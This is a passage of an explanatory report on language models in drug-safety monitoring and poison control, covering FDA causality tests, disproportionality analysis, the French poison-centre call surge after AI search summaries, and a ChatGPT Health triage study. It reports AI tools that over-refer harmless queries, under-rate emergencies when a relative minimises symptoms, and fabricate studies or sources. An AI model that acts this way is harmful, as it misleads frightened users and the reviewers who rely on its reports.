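Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of language models on this scale in *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*. They chose 55 cases from 2024 reports in the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) adverse event database. Each case involved several drugs, which gave 337 judgements about whether a particular drug had caused the event. Three experts judged every drug independently and the majority decided, with a fourth expert for cases where all three differed.

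Four models then made the same judgements five times each, with six kinds of prompt. One prompt contained only instructions. Three asked the model to reason step by step, to reason several times and take the most common answer, or to follow worked examples. The other two were more elaborate and had the model alternate reasoning with actions or explore several lines of reasoning. The table gives each model's results with its best prompt. The last row gives the results of a program that always answers "unlikely".

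| Model | Accuracy | Cohen's kappa with the experts | Agreement between its own runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 80% | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70% | 0.51 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69% | 0.50 | 0.88 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 0.44 | 0.82 |
| Always "unlikely" | 61% | 0 | 1 |

The experts rated 205 of the 337 drugs "unlikely", which is why the last row scores so well. Patients in these cases had up to 11 suspected drugs, and most of the drugs on a long list did not cause the reaction. The worst combination of model and prompt was right 58% of the time, slightly less often than a program that ignored the report. The choice of prompt made only a modest difference for the Gemini models.

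The best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed with the experts on 91% of the drugs they rated "unlikely", 79% of those rated "probable" and 92% of those rated "certain", though only five drugs were rated "certain". It agreed on 28% of the 39 drugs rated "possible", and rated 41% of them "unlikely" and 32% "probable" instead. Its answers hardly changed between runs, so running it again would not have exposed these errors.

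Ha and colleagues suggest that models could do a first sort of the FDA's reports and that experts should carefully review the ones a model calls "possible". But in a typical run, the best model put 28 of the 39 drugs that experts had rated "possible" into another category, so it would not flag most of the doubtful cases for careful review. If a regulator set aside every drug that the model called "unlikely", it would miss about 23 of the 131 drugs that experts had rated "possible" or higher. New dangers are likely to be among them, because the early cases of an unknown reaction usually come with incomplete information and another plausible explanation.

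Human experts also find this category hard. In a first trial on five cases, the three experts fell short of even a moderate target for agreement, and they reached it only after discussing how to interpret the criteria. In the main study their kappa was 0.76. The models were therefore judged against an opinion shaped by discussion among the experts, and no test can show whether the drug was really the cause.

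Real reports are also much messier than the ones in the study. The researchers accepted only cases that gave exact start and end dates for every drug and met two other conditions. Of the 6,228 reports from 2024 in which a reaction had returned when the patient restarted the drug, only 30 qualified. The models received lists of drugs, dates and events with no narrative, so they did not have to work out the timing from a sentence such as "she has been on it since the spring".

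An earlier test by Abate and colleagues, as described by Ha and colleagues, gave weaker results. ChatGPT agreed with experts in 71% of assessments of reports of heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, and Gemini in 53%. Gemini's answers also varied markedly between repeated runs. FDA officials said in 2024 that judging the cause still required human expertise, according to Citeline's *AI and Adverse Events*, and the 2026 results give little reason to change that view.

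### Checking a suspicion against a trusted text

An assessor also wants to know whether the drug is already known to cause the event. Searching for that takes time, and a language model can help by finding and reading the right document.

*AskFDALabel*, a 2024 poster by Wu, Xu and colleagues, describes a tool that FDA scientists built for this. When someone asks about a drug, a language model picks out the drug's name and lists its other names. The program uses these names to fetch the current official labelling from the FDA's database, and the model reads the relevant sections and cites them in its answer. For liver injury, it looks for terms such as "jaundice" and grades the worst one from 1 (fatty liver) to 8 (death, fatal liver failure or a transplant).

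| Task | Drugs | Recall | Precision | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the label link the drug to liver injury? | 208 | 99% | 97% | 0.98 |
| Does the label link the drug to heart damage? | 1,153 | 89% | 97% | 0.93 |
| List every reaction in the label, exact wording | 200 | 83% | 86% | 0.83 |
| The same, accepting similar wording | 200 | 94% | 91% | 0.91 |

Human reviewers had already classified these drugs, and the prompt for liver injury followed criteria set by liver specialists, so the high scores mean that the model read labels much as people do. Wu and colleagues write that the tool beat earlier programs on the last task, but this depends on the looser matching. When the wording had to match exactly, the tool scored 0.83, below two earlier systems (0.85 and 0.89).

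One of the tool's published prompts also contains a numbering error. The supplement to *Leveraging FDA Labeling Documents and Large Language Model to Enhance Annotation, Profiling* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the prompt that sorts questions by type. The prompt numbers the heart-damage task 4, but its worked example of a heart-damage question gives the answer as task 3, which is a different task. The model may well have sorted these questions correctly anyway, and the error may exist only in the supplement.

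Rao and colleagues built a system that uses the LiverTox reference work to answer broader questions about the liver. Three liver specialists graded answers to 25 questions on a scale of 1 to 5, without knowing which model had written each answer. GPT-4o averaged 4.47 with passages from LiverTox and 3.67 from memory. None of the 100 answers written with passages contained an invented statement, but with so few answers, the true rate of answers with invented statements could still be around 3%.

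When the researchers told GPT-4o to use LiverTox without giving it the text, it scored 3.47, no better than before. It wrote that LiverTox gives the epilepsy drug phenytoin a likelihood score of C for liver injury, but the real score is A, for a well-known cause. An assessor would be more likely to believe that answer because it names a source. Mistral-7B, a small and weak open model, averaged only 3.76 even with the retrieved passages.

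The specialists counted any statement that was not in LiverTox as invented, which favours models with access to LiverTox. Neither this test nor the FDA's involved a patient. A doctor can learn from a label or reference work that a drug can cause liver injury, but not whether it injured a particular patient's liver.

Such tools have a more awkward limit when used to find new dangers. A reaction may be missing from the label because the drug does not cause it, or because nobody has noticed the link yet. A model that treats the label as complete would give lower scores to the reports a regulator most needs to see. It would be safer to use the lookup to sort reports into listed and unlisted reactions, and to have people read the unlisted ones first.

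### Comparing many reports

Regulators cannot use spontaneous reports to calculate how often a drug causes a reaction, because they don't know how many people took the drug or how many reactions went unreported. They can check whether an event makes up a larger share of the reports on one drug than of the reports on other drugs, a method called disproportionality analysis.

Suppose a database holds 100,000 reports, 1,000 of them about one drug:

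| | Reports that mention the event | Reports that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 500 | 98,500 | 99,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio divides one share by the other:

ratio = (20 / 1,000) / (500 / 99,000) = 2.0% / 0.505% = 3.96

The event is about four times as common among reports on this drug. The reporting odds ratio uses odds instead of shares and gives 4.02 here. *AI in pharmacovigilance*, from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), lists both ratios as established methods. A common rule of thumb treats a ratio of 2 or more, with at least three reports and a statistical test, as worth investigating. A ratio of four does not mean that the drug quadruples anyone's risk.

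A language model that reads the narratives and records the events can distort this ratio, and so can the way people report. The table starts from the same counts and changes one factor at a time.

| What changes | Event reports for the drug | Event reports for other drugs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 of 1,000 | 500 of 99,000 | 4.0 |
| The model misses half of all the events | 10 of 1,000 | 250 of 99,000 | 4.0 |
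| The model wrongly adds the event to a further 1% of all reports | 30 of 1,000 | 1,490 of 99,000 | 2.0 |
| The model wrongly adds it to a further 1% of this drug's reports only | 30 of 1,000 | 500 of 99,000 | 5.9 |
| Staff find that 5 of the 20 reports are duplicates | 15 of 995 | 500 of 99,000 | 3.0 |
| A news story prompts 20 more people to report the event | 40 of 1,020 | 500 of 99,000 | 7.8 |

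Missed events do little harm to the estimate if the model misses them equally often for every drug. The ratio stays the same, but its 95% confidence interval widens from about 2.5–6.2 to 2.1–7.4.

False events are worse, because even a 1% error rate adds 990 false events to the other drugs' 500 real ones and halves the ratio, which then falls just short of the rule of thumb. With a rarer event, the signal disappears. If only 2 of the drug's reports and 50 of the others mentioned the event, the ratio would again be about 4, but the same error rate would reduce it to 1.1. A model whose counts go straight into this calculation therefore needs very high specificity.

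Errors that favour one drug raise the ratio instead. Ten false events among the drug's own reports raise it from 4 to almost 6. A model could make such errors if its training text linked the drug to the event, because it might then classify an ambiguous report as a case. Its results would then seem to confirm a suspicion that came from news stories in its training text.

Researchers have done little work on this step. Of the 49 studies in the review by Schreier and colleagues, 23 used language models to pick out names of drugs and events, and only six went on to a disproportionality analysis. Ha and colleagues propose having a model choose the suspected drugs and comparing the resulting ratios with those based on the drugs listed as suspects in the reports, but they have not yet done so.

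### Duplicates, publicity and delay

A patient, a doctor and the drug's manufacturer may all report the same reaction, so regulators have to recognise the three reports as one case. The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the FDA's parent department, lists a program for this in its inventory of AI projects. HHS's *Artificial Intelligence-based Deduplication Algorithm for Classification of Duplicate Reports* describes how the program extracts clinical features from the free text, combines them with the coded fields, and estimates the probability that two reports describe the same case. The FDA designed it to run on every old and new report in its drug database.

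The program has to work with incomplete reports. FDA (2025) slides show that age was missing from 22% of reports in 2002 and 44% in 2018. One FDA project fills in missing ages with a rule that takes the first number in the narrative followed by "years" or "years old". The rule needs no training data, but it would presumably record an adult as ten years old if the report began "has had asthma for 10 years". A language model should do better on such sentences. Merging similar reports too readily is also dangerous, because ten patients of one clinic who react to the same contaminated batch on the same day will produce ten very similar reports.

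Publicity affects the number of reports even when the drug stays the same. In October 2026, HHS (2026) announced measures on vaccine injury. They include payments to doctors who report suspected side effects, according to *HHS launches new plan to strengthen vaccine injury research, reporting* (Alvarado, 2026). If the payments work, reports will rise even if the vaccines are as safe as before. The ratios could rise or fall, depending on which events doctors choose to report.

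Social media has the same weakness. *The side effects no one reported* (Sandle, 2026) describes an AI search of Reddit that linked weight-loss drugs to menstrual changes, chills and fatigue. These are reasonable leads, but people who read about a side effect may start to notice it in themselves, one person can post many times, and rapid weight loss could itself cause some of these symptoms.

Some of the delay is administrative. In March 2026 the FDA reduced it by launching a single system for adverse event reports, which publishes them as they arrive instead of every quarter. Faster publication doesn't shorten the weeks or months before a doctor suspects the drug and writes a report. Programs that search hospital notes could shorten that wait, as the daily search for vaccine reactions in Victoria does. There is also interest in automating the reading of reports, because the FDA's older databases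 took in about 6 million a year on all kinds of products. At ten minutes each, reading them would take a million hours, or more than 500 people working full time.

### Watching poison-centre calls

Poison centres avoid much of the delay because people ring soon after an incident and the centres upload their codes within minutes. Few of their cases are drug reactions (2.5% in 2024), but their records can also reveal dangerous products and new patterns of misuse.

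Laundry detergent pods are one documented case. In 2012, when the pods were fairly new, American poison centres were taking calls about small children who had bitten into them. That October the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, reported that the centres had recorded 1,008 exposures to laundry detergent from 17 May to 17 June, 485 of them to pods. Where the age was known, 94% of the pod cases were children aged five or younger.

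Higher pod sales alone could have explained those counts. But young children who had swallowed or touched pods also had stomach trouble, breathing problems or reduced alertness more often than those exposed to ordinary detergent. This comparison resembles a disproportionality analysis, and it is stronger evidence than a rising count because higher sales alone would not make each case more severe. It could still be biased if parents rang about ordinary detergent only after larger spills.

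This analysis needed no language model, since specialists had recorded the product and the symptoms. A model would be more useful for dangers that have no code yet. If the three-year-old had opened her paracetamol syrup because the safety cap was faulty, for example, only the centre's own narrative would mention the cap. One such narrative would prove nothing, but if a model found the same complaint in ten narratives from eight states within a month, that would justify a call to the manufacturer. No published study appears to show a language model discovering a new danger in poison-centre records in this way. A large part of the difficulty is that the narratives are scattered among the centres.

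### What regulators use now

The FDA gives all its staff a language model called Elsa. When the FDA launched Elsa in June 2025, it listed summarising adverse events among the tool's uses. *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026) reports that early versions sometimes fabricated studies or misrepresented research. Since May 2026 the FDA has been connecting Elsa to its internal data, so staff no longer have to upload documents for each question. The agency says that human experts verify the output.

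Jeremy Walsh, the FDA's chief AI officer, told RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, that Elsa cannot invent facts when it works from a document library and has to cite its sources, though it can otherwise. The LiverTox test gives his claim some support. But a model can cite the right report and still misread it. If a summary wrongly records an emergency department visit after an injection as a hospital admission, the reaction appears to meet the regulator's definition of serious. A reviewer would catch this only by opening the original report. Athni adds that an error in one connected system can spread into later work. Athni also notes that HHS dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 before rehiring some of them, which could leave too few people to check for errors.

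European regulators describe narrower uses. According to EMA's *2025 AI Observatory report* (2026), the network of national agencies uses AI tools, including language models and older methods, to screen the scientific literature for drug reactions and sort incoming safety information. Slawther (2025), in *EMA Unveils AI Tool That Improves Pharmacovigilance Signal Detection*, reported that EMA has also presented an AI tool for detecting signals.

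The most contested project concerns the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), which accepts reports from anyone in the United States. FDA staff began work on a language model for it in December 2023. HHS's *LLM-Assisted VAERS Analyses* says the tool is meant to answer reviewers' queries. Mother Jones' *Health Department Will Mine Unverified Vaccine Injury Claims With New AI Tool* (2026), first published by Wired, reports that by the next inventory the aim had grown to finding patterns and generating hypotheses about harm from vaccines. The department had not yet deployed the tool.

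VAERS reports have revealed real dangers, including a rare clotting disorder after the Johnson & Johnson COVID-19 vaccine and heart inflammation after the mRNA vaccines. But VAERS has no comparison group and doesn't record how many people received each vaccine, so a pattern in it can only be a starting point for investigation. Experts quoted by Mother Jones fear that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a long-standing critic of vaccines, could use the model's hypotheses as if they were findings.

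A dispute that did not involve the model shows how this could happen. An FDA official reportedly blamed the COVID-19 vaccine for the deaths of at least ten children without citing evidence, although FDA staff had already reviewed those reports. More than a dozen former FDA commissioners objected to the stricter vaccine rules that the official proposed. Jesse Goodman, an infectious disease physician at Georgetown University, thinks a language model might detect unknown problems, but he expects many false alerts that skilled people will need to follow up. The CDC, which runs VAERS jointly with the FDA, has made deep cuts to its staff.

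## What happens when the public asks a chatbot about a poisoning?

The father of the three-year-old might type "child drank paracetamol syrup" into a search engine or a chatbot instead of ringing a poison centre first, and no clinician would see the answer before he acted on it. He would take up a specialist's time unnecessarily if the answer was too alarming, and might keep a poisoned child at home if it was too reassuring. Evidence of both errors appeared in 2026.

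### The French surge

Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, according to PPC Land's *Google ends France AI Overviews blackout as 68 users flagged the gap* (2026). These are summaries written by a language model and shown above the ordinary search results. Google launched AI Mode, a conversational version of its search engine, the same day.

Four months later, the news agency AFP visited the poison centre at the Lariboisière–Fernand-Widal hospital in Paris for a story published by Noovo Info as *Manger du moisi, c'est grave?* (2026). The centre handles about 40,000 poisonings a year, or 110 a day. Jérôme Langrand, who runs it, said calls had risen by as much as 100% or more since 23 July, when he says the summaries began. In at least half of the calls, people said they had consulted Google or ChatGPT. Some apologised for calling about something they thought harmless, and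 explained that the AI had frightened them and given them the number. One caller asked about a yoghurt a day past its date, and another about a salad that had had a slug in it.

The increases in other cities varied a great deal:

| Centre | Rise in July and August | Estimated rise from 23 July on | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marseille | 78% | 121% | 140% |
| Bordeaux | 51% | 79% | – |
| Lyon | 33% | 51% | – |
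| Toulouse | 22% | 34% | 150% to 200% |

The third column assumes that the AFP figures cover both whole months and that calls were normal until 22 July. Only 40 of the 62 days came after that, so the rise on those days must have been about one and a half times the two-month average. For Marseille, this puts the summer figure close to the 140% that the centre's director gave in November. The later figure for Toulouse comes from Korvaul (2026), in *Pourquoi les centres antipoison sont submergés d'appels depuis plusieurs mois ?*, who reports 250 to 300 calls a day instead of about a hundred. Either calls there kept rising through the autumn or the two reports counted different things.

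### How a harmless call delays an urgent one

The Marseille centre has a single telephone line, which only one person answers at night. Katharina Von Fabeck, its director, told AFP that emergency and intensive-care doctors use the same line as the public, sometimes for a patient in a coma who urgently needs an antidote. Staff also have to code and write up every call, including calls about yoghurt.

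Waiting times grow much faster than the number of calls. Suppose that the person on duty needs six minutes per call, including the record, and that calls arrive at random and vary in length. A standard formula for queues then gives

average wait = average call length × busy share / (1 − busy share),

where "busy share" is the proportion of time the person spends on calls. With four calls an hour the person is busy 40% of the time, and a new caller waits four minutes on average. With eight calls an hour the busy share is 80% and the average wait is 24 minutes. Doubling the calls has made the wait six times as long, for the doctor with the comatose patient as well as for everybody else. At ten calls an hour the queue never clears. These numbers are invented, and in practice some callers would hang up, but a centre that coped well in June could be in serious trouble by August.

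Von Fabeck reported 40 calls an hour between 18:30 and 22:00, which at six minutes each would keep four people continuously busy. That rate probably describes the worst evenings, since it would produce 140 calls in three and a half hours, and Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT напугал, Google перестраховался, врачи не справляются*, puts the Marseille average at about 200 a day. Von Fabeck said the delays could harm patients but gave no case in which they had. The harm to staff is clearer, since two doctors had already left the Paris centre's rota.

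### Did Google's summaries cause the surge?

The timing and the callers' own accounts both support the claim. When a caller says that an AI answer supplied the number, that is direct evidence about that call. The rise is also too large to be ordinary growth. For comparison, questions to Sweden's poison centre rose by nearly 5% in 2025 (Giftinformationscentralen, 2026), and consultations in Switzerland rose by 3.7% in 2024 (Tox Info Suisse, *Press releases*).

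However, Google launched the feature nationwide at once, so no French region can serve as a comparison group. AFP does not say which period the percentages are measured against. If it was the spring, summer visitors could explain some of the rise in Marseille and Bordeaux, but not in Paris, which empties in August. The start was also less abrupt than Langrand's account suggests, since Sortiraparis' *Google Overview lands in France* (2026) describes the rollout as gradual.

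Callers' statements about using AI tools are better evidence of why an individual called than of why total calls rose. Even if calls to the Paris centre doubled from 110 to 220 a day and half of the callers said they had consulted an AI tool, that wouldn't show that the tools caused the 110 extra calls. "Consulted Google" could mean an ordinary search, and some people who would have rung anyway now look online first. ChatGPT was also available in France long before July, so it can't explain a sudden jump that month.

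Belgium is the hardest case to reconcile with the causal claim. Google launched AI Overviews there on 26 March 2025, yet calls about exposures rose by only 1.33% that year, according to Centre Antipoisons' *Rapport Annuel 2025* (2026). The centre did notice calls that AI tools had prompted, and describes some as very pertinent referrals and others as involving no risk of poisoning. But there is no sign of a surge in yoghurt calls. Calls about food rose by 2.16%, but the centre counts food supplements in that category, and without them food calls fell by about 5%. Requests for information, which would normally include a question asked before eating the yoghurt, also fell. The centre attributes that fall to its website and press work, but the redesigned website opened only on 1 December 2025, too late to have had much effect on the year's figures.

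Bluewin's *Number of calls to the Swiss poison control hotline continues to rise* (2026) reports that calls rose again in 2025, but they had been rising every year before the summaries appeared.

So the same product did not produce a comparable surge in the neighbouring country. Google may have changed the summaries in the sixteen months between the two launches, perhaps to give out emergency numbers more readily, or the difference may come from AI Mode, which launched in France on the same day as the summaries. Both explanations are guesses. AI answers still probably caused much of the French rise, because nothing else known to have changed in late July would double calls in Paris, but exactly how much is uncertain. Counting the patients whom the centres sent to hospital would help show whether the extra calls were needed. If that number stayed flat while calls doubled, the extra calls were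 mostly needless. If it rose too, the summaries may have brought some real poisonings to the centres' attention.

### What the centres have asked for

On 14 October the association of French poison centres asked the health ministry for €2 million a year, about €250,000 for each of the eight centres. The ministry told AFP that it was studying solutions. A doctor who also does AI research at the Paris public hospitals wrote to Google, Mistral AI and the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, asking them to improve their tools' answers. By 26 November none had replied. A week later, *À cause de l'IA, les centres antipoison sont saturés* (Jonniaux, 2026) still described centres whose workload had doubled, often over minor concerns.

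Korvaul attributes the cautious answers to developers wanting to avoid legal liability, which is plausible, but no company has confirmed it. A referral costs the company nothing, while the poison centre pays for the call. A referral is also defensible when a search query leaves out the facts that determine the risk. The query "Child drank paracetamol syrup" doesn't include the child's weight, the dose or the time, and a summary at the top of a results page appears without follow-up questions. But a query about yoghurt a day past its date contains nearly everything needed to say that it is harmless.

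The centres have considered a recorded message suggesting that patients without symptoms ring back during office hours. This would shorten the evening queue, but it would be dangerous for the girl with the syrup, who has no symptoms and could miss the eight-hour window for acetylcysteine if her father waited until morning. According to Antipov, the doctors are reluctant to discourage calls because they fear missing a real poisoning.

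A separate line for hospitals would be safer if somebody is free to answer it. The centres are also thinking of adding more information to their websites, as the Belgians have done, though AFP reports that it is too early to know whether that has worked. Google builds its summaries from web pages, so a clear page on expired yoghurt could improve the summary as well as reassure people who read the page. A centre could instead use Google's setting for keeping its pages out of the summaries, but that would remove an expert source, and the telephone number would remain on many other sites.

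### ChatGPT Health and the emergencies it under-rated

The best-known evidence of the opposite error concerns ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for personal health questions that OpenAI launched in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, by Ramaswamy and colleagues at Mount Sinai in New York, appeared in *Nature Medicine* that February.

Clinicians wrote 60 vignettes covering 21 areas of medicine, and physicians decided how urgent each one was, from staying at home to going to an emergency department immediately. The researchers gave ChatGPT Health 16 versions of each vignette, producing 960 answers. The versions varied the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced obstacles to getting care, and whether a relative or friend played down the symptoms.

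ChatGPT Health rated 52% of the emergencies as less urgent than they were. It recognised classic ones such as stroke and severe allergic reactions, but it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours for diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, and for breathing that was about to fail. It also gave the right level of urgency for only 35% of the non-urgent cases. A single tool can therefore send healthy people to a doctor and keep very ill ones at home, and making it more cautious overall would fix only the second problem.

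In borderline cases, the odds that the recommendation changed were 11.7 times as high when the message said that a relative or friend had minimised the symptoms (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6), and most of the changes were towards less urgent care. If 5% of recommendations would otherwise have changed, that ratio would raise the share to about 38%. The interval is very wide, but even its lower end would matter in accidental poisonings, because parents naturally report what reassures them. The girl's father, for example, would probably write that she is playing and looks well.

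The study also looked at messages about suicidal thoughts. ChatGPT Health is supposed to show these users a notice directing them to a crisis line, but it did so less reliably when they had described a specific method. For poison centres this may be the most worrying result, since most exposures among American teenagers are intentional, and a teenager who names the tablets is in more danger than one who doesn't.

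OpenAI said that it welcomed independent research and keeps updating the model, but that the study did not reflect how people typically use the product. This objection has some merit, because the researchers made the chatbot choose one of four levels from a complete description, whereas in an ordinary conversation it could ask questions. *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, a partial replication on five general-purpose models, found that some of them picked too low a level when forced to choose, but told the same patient to seek emergency care when they could answer in their own words. That weakens the 52% figure as an estimate of everyday risk. It doesn't show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because ChatGPT Health was not among the five models and real users leave out details that a clinician would put in a vignette. The 960 answers also came from only 60 vignettes,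 so the result for emergencies is based on far fewer than 960 distinct cases.

The study covered general medicine, so it can't show how often ChatGPT Health would miss a poisoning. But in the emergencies ChatGPT Health missed, as in an early paracetamol overdose, the patient may not yet look as ill as the facts imply.

### Documented harms

A 60-year-old man in Washington state asked ChatGPT how to replace the table salt in his diet, swapped it for a bromide compound, and went to hospital with hallucinations. Santos Meireles (2025) reports in *Man asks ChatGPT for advice on how to cut salt* that three doctors from the University of Washington described the case in *Annals of Internal Medicine*. The diagnosis of bromide poisoning is well established, but the doctors never saw the man's conversation with ChatGPT. When they put a similar question to an older version, it listed bromide as a substitute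 without a specific health warning. The man may have taken an answer about chemistry as advice about food.

Drummond's *Instead of AI, Try Poison Control*, an article from the University of Virginia's health system, describes an older man in Japan who grilled wild mushrooms after an AI tool told him they were edible, and began vomiting within half an hour. In the Turkish case report about herbal tea, a chatbot correctly identified a poisonous plant. A wrong answer is much more dangerous before a meal, when the person can still decide not to eat, than after it.

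The most serious allegation concerns Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old Californian who died after taking a combination of drugs. A lawsuit against OpenAI claims that ChatGPT's advice encouraged the drug use that killed him. Drummond reports as fact that the chatbot reassured him, but this remains a claim in the lawsuit. Even a full record of the conversation might not settle how much the advice contributed to his death, because a court would have to judge what he would have done without it.

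The California Poison Control System has warned of a pattern that could produce such advice. Craig Smollin, medical director of its San Francisco division, says in Lassen News' *California Poison Control System warns* that chatbots often begin with good answers but can move into unsafe ones, for instance when a user repeats a question. He also says that they cannot safely evaluate an exposure, because the risk depends on age, weight, dose, timing and the exact product. A chatbot could ask for all five, which weakens this second objection, but nothing requires it to, and a frightened parent may not know which answers matter.

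No one can calculate a rate of harm from such cases, because journalists and doctors write up the bad outcomes and seldom report on people who get sound advice and recover. Rutgers University, home of New Jersey's poison centre, has described a caller whom a chatbot correctly sent to poison control, and the Belgian centre evidently receives such calls too.

### Websites with fixed questions

The public can already use webPOISONCONTROL, a website run by the National Capital Poison Center in Washington, which selects from fixed answers and so cannot invent one. The user picks the product from a list or enters the barcode or the code printed on a tablet, then gives the person's age and weight, the amount, the time since exposure and any symptoms. Rules written by toxicologists compare the dose with a threshold for that product, and the site tells the user to stay at home, go to an emergency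 department or ring a poison centre. It is meant for simple accidents and refers more complicated cases, such as pregnancy, to the telephone. PoisonHelp also leads the user through set questions.

Such a site cannot skip the question about weight, and a reassuring remark from a relative makes no difference because there is no box for it. But it can't follow up an unexpected answer. The girl's father doesn't know how full the bottle was, so the safest amount to enter is a full bottle, which could easily put her over the threshold. A specialist would ask when the family last used the syrup and have him measure what is left, and might find that she can stay at home.

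Chary, Reid and Litovitz compared webPOISONCONTROL and PoisonHelp with poison specialists on 800 low-risk cases, and both sites advised far fewer people to stay at home than the specialists had. At those rates, webPOISONCONTROL would lead to up to 380 calls for every 1,000 such people, and PoisonHelp up to 830. Excessive referral is therefore an old problem with automated advice, and a French centre might be no better off if Google's summaries pointed to a site like PoisonHelp. The comparison favoured webPOISONCONTROL, and Litovitz long directed the centre that runs it. However, the specialists' decisions came from a poison centre's records, and the gap between the two sites is too large for a slight bias in the set-up to explain.

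No published study appears to have tested a chatbot on the same 800 cases. Such a study would show whether a chatbot advises more or fewer people to phone than the fixed rules do, and how many dangerous cases it advises to stay at home. A chatbot could also work together with the rules. A language model could turn the father's message into the entries that the rules need, ask him for any missing information, and leave the decision to the rules, much as ALLMTS does with the guidelines for telephone nurses.

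## How should such a tool be tested, and what do the rules require?

Testing a chatbot on those 800 low-risk poison-centre cases would be cheap and would show how often it advised home care for a dangerous case. This test could not show whether a frightened father would describe the exposure as well as a toxicologist did, or follow the advice. Answering those questions takes tests that cost more and are closer to real care.

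| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Vignettes | Whether the model knows the toxicology | How it copes with missing, wrong or irrelevant details |
| Past records | How accurate it is on a hospital's real mix of patients | What staff would have done with its answers |
| Silent running beside staff | Whether it works on live data and answers in time | Whether it changes anyone's decisions |
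| Trial with patients | Whether patients get better or faster care | Rare harms, or the effect of later versions |
| Monitoring after release | Rare harms and changes over time | What would have happened without the tool |

Vignettes suit rare poisonings because a toxicologist can write twenty cases of cyanide poisoning in an afternoon, while a hospital may see one in ten years. The writer can also change one detail at a time. If the largest dose a three-year-old could have drunk rises from 50 to 300 milligrams of paracetamol per kilogram and the model's advice stays the same, something is wrong with the model. A model that fails such cases needs no further testing, but a pass is only weak evidence in its favour, because the writer chose which clues to include.

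When researchers test a model on past records, they have to remove everything recorded after the moment of the decision. Srirag and colleagues found that triage studies typically use notes containing information that staff gathered later in the visit, which makes models look more accurate than they would be at the front desk. Studies of models that write up consultations have a similar flaw, since they assume clean transcripts with the speakers correctly labelled. Of the 46 papers in the survey, only 11 had people judge the output in addition to automated scoring, and 19 described methods that might transfer to emergency care but had not been tried there.

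In silent running, the model reads live records but staff never see its answers. This reveals problems such as missing blood pressures and slow servers without putting patients at risk. Researchers must decide beforehand what to do when the model flags a patient whom staff have sent to the waiting room. The test is no longer silent if they step in every time, but they may watch someone deteriorate if they never do. One compromise is for an off-duty toxicologist to review the most serious disagreements within minutes, ring the department if the danger is real, and record each call as a study result.

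A randomised trial assigns patients at random to care with or without the tool. Randomising individual patients works badly, because a nurse who has seen the tool's suggestions all morning may judge the next patient differently even when that patient is assigned to care without it. Researchers can randomise whole hospitals or weeks instead. They should measure outcomes the tool could plausibly change, such as the time from arrival to antidote or the number of healthy toddlers a poison centre sends to hospital.

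Once the tool is in use, a hospital has to check a sample of the tool's reassuring answers, because staff won't report mistakes they don't notice, such as a missed poisoning. For example, a pharmacist could take 50 patients a month whom the tool rated as non-urgent and find out what happened to them.

### How many cases are enough?

Suppose a model handles 25 dangerous poisonings without a dangerous miss. If its true miss rate were 5%, it would still have a 28% chance of getting through all 25 (0.95^25 = 0.28). The highest miss rate that is compatible with a clean result, at 95% confidence, is

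upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n),

where n is the number of cases.

| Dangerous cases with no miss | Highest compatible miss rate |
|---|---|
| 25 | 11.3% |
| 60 | 4.9% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If a model misses none of the cases in a test, dividing three by the number of cases gives an approximate upper limit on its miss rate, at one-sided 95% confidence. Ruling out a miss rate of 1% therefore takes about 300 cases with no misses, 473 with one miss and 628 with two.

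Only patients who would come to harm if the model missed them count towards these totals. In the National Poison Data System, major effects and deaths made up 1.8% of exposures in 2024, so a researcher would need about 16,700 ordinary poison-centre cases to find 300 of them. If a hospital emergency department has 40,000 visits a year, 1% of them for poisoning, and one poisoned patient in ten is in serious danger, it would see 40 such patients a year and take seven and a half years to collect 300. Ten such hospitals together could collect them in nine months.

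Asking about the same patient many times doesn't help, because repeated answers, like those in the ChatGPT Health study, are not new cases.

Trials of such a tool can feasibly measure time to treatment, but mostly not deaths, because detecting a difference in deaths takes far more patients. Suppose 2% of poisoned patients in intensive care die, as among the American children who did not see a toxicologist, and a tool would lower that to 1.5%. A trial would need about 10,800 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If the outcome is instead the time to an antidote, with a standard deviation of an hour, and the tool saves 15 minutes, about 250 patients in each group are enough. Randomising whole hospitals raises both numbers, because patients at the same hospital resemble each other. With 20 patients per hospital and a modest correlation of 0.05 between them,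 a trial needs roughly twice as many patients.

Small numbers of cases also make monitoring harder. If a tool misses 5% of dangerous poisonings and a hospital sees one such case a week, the hospital should expect two or three misses a year. An unchanged tool would still miss five or more in about 12% of years, so five misses in a year would be only weak evidence that the tool had got worse. Hospitals would have to pool their results to notice a decline quickly.

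### Failures that an accuracy score hides

Even a large test can miss failures that appear only when people use the tool, or when the drugs, the wording or the model change.

The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. Staff may act on bad advice, or fail to act because the computer did not prompt them. The FDA expects the problem to be worse when a decision is urgent, since there is less time to consider anything else.

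Ihsan Qazi and others tested how wrong suggestions from a model affect doctors' diagnoses in Pakistan in 2025, with 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with suggestions from ChatGPT. Half of them received suggestions in which the researchers had planted errors for three of the six cases, and they scored about 73%, compared with about 85% for the others. Similarly, the graders in the Chinese ward-round study gave their best marks to the model whose records contained the most errors.

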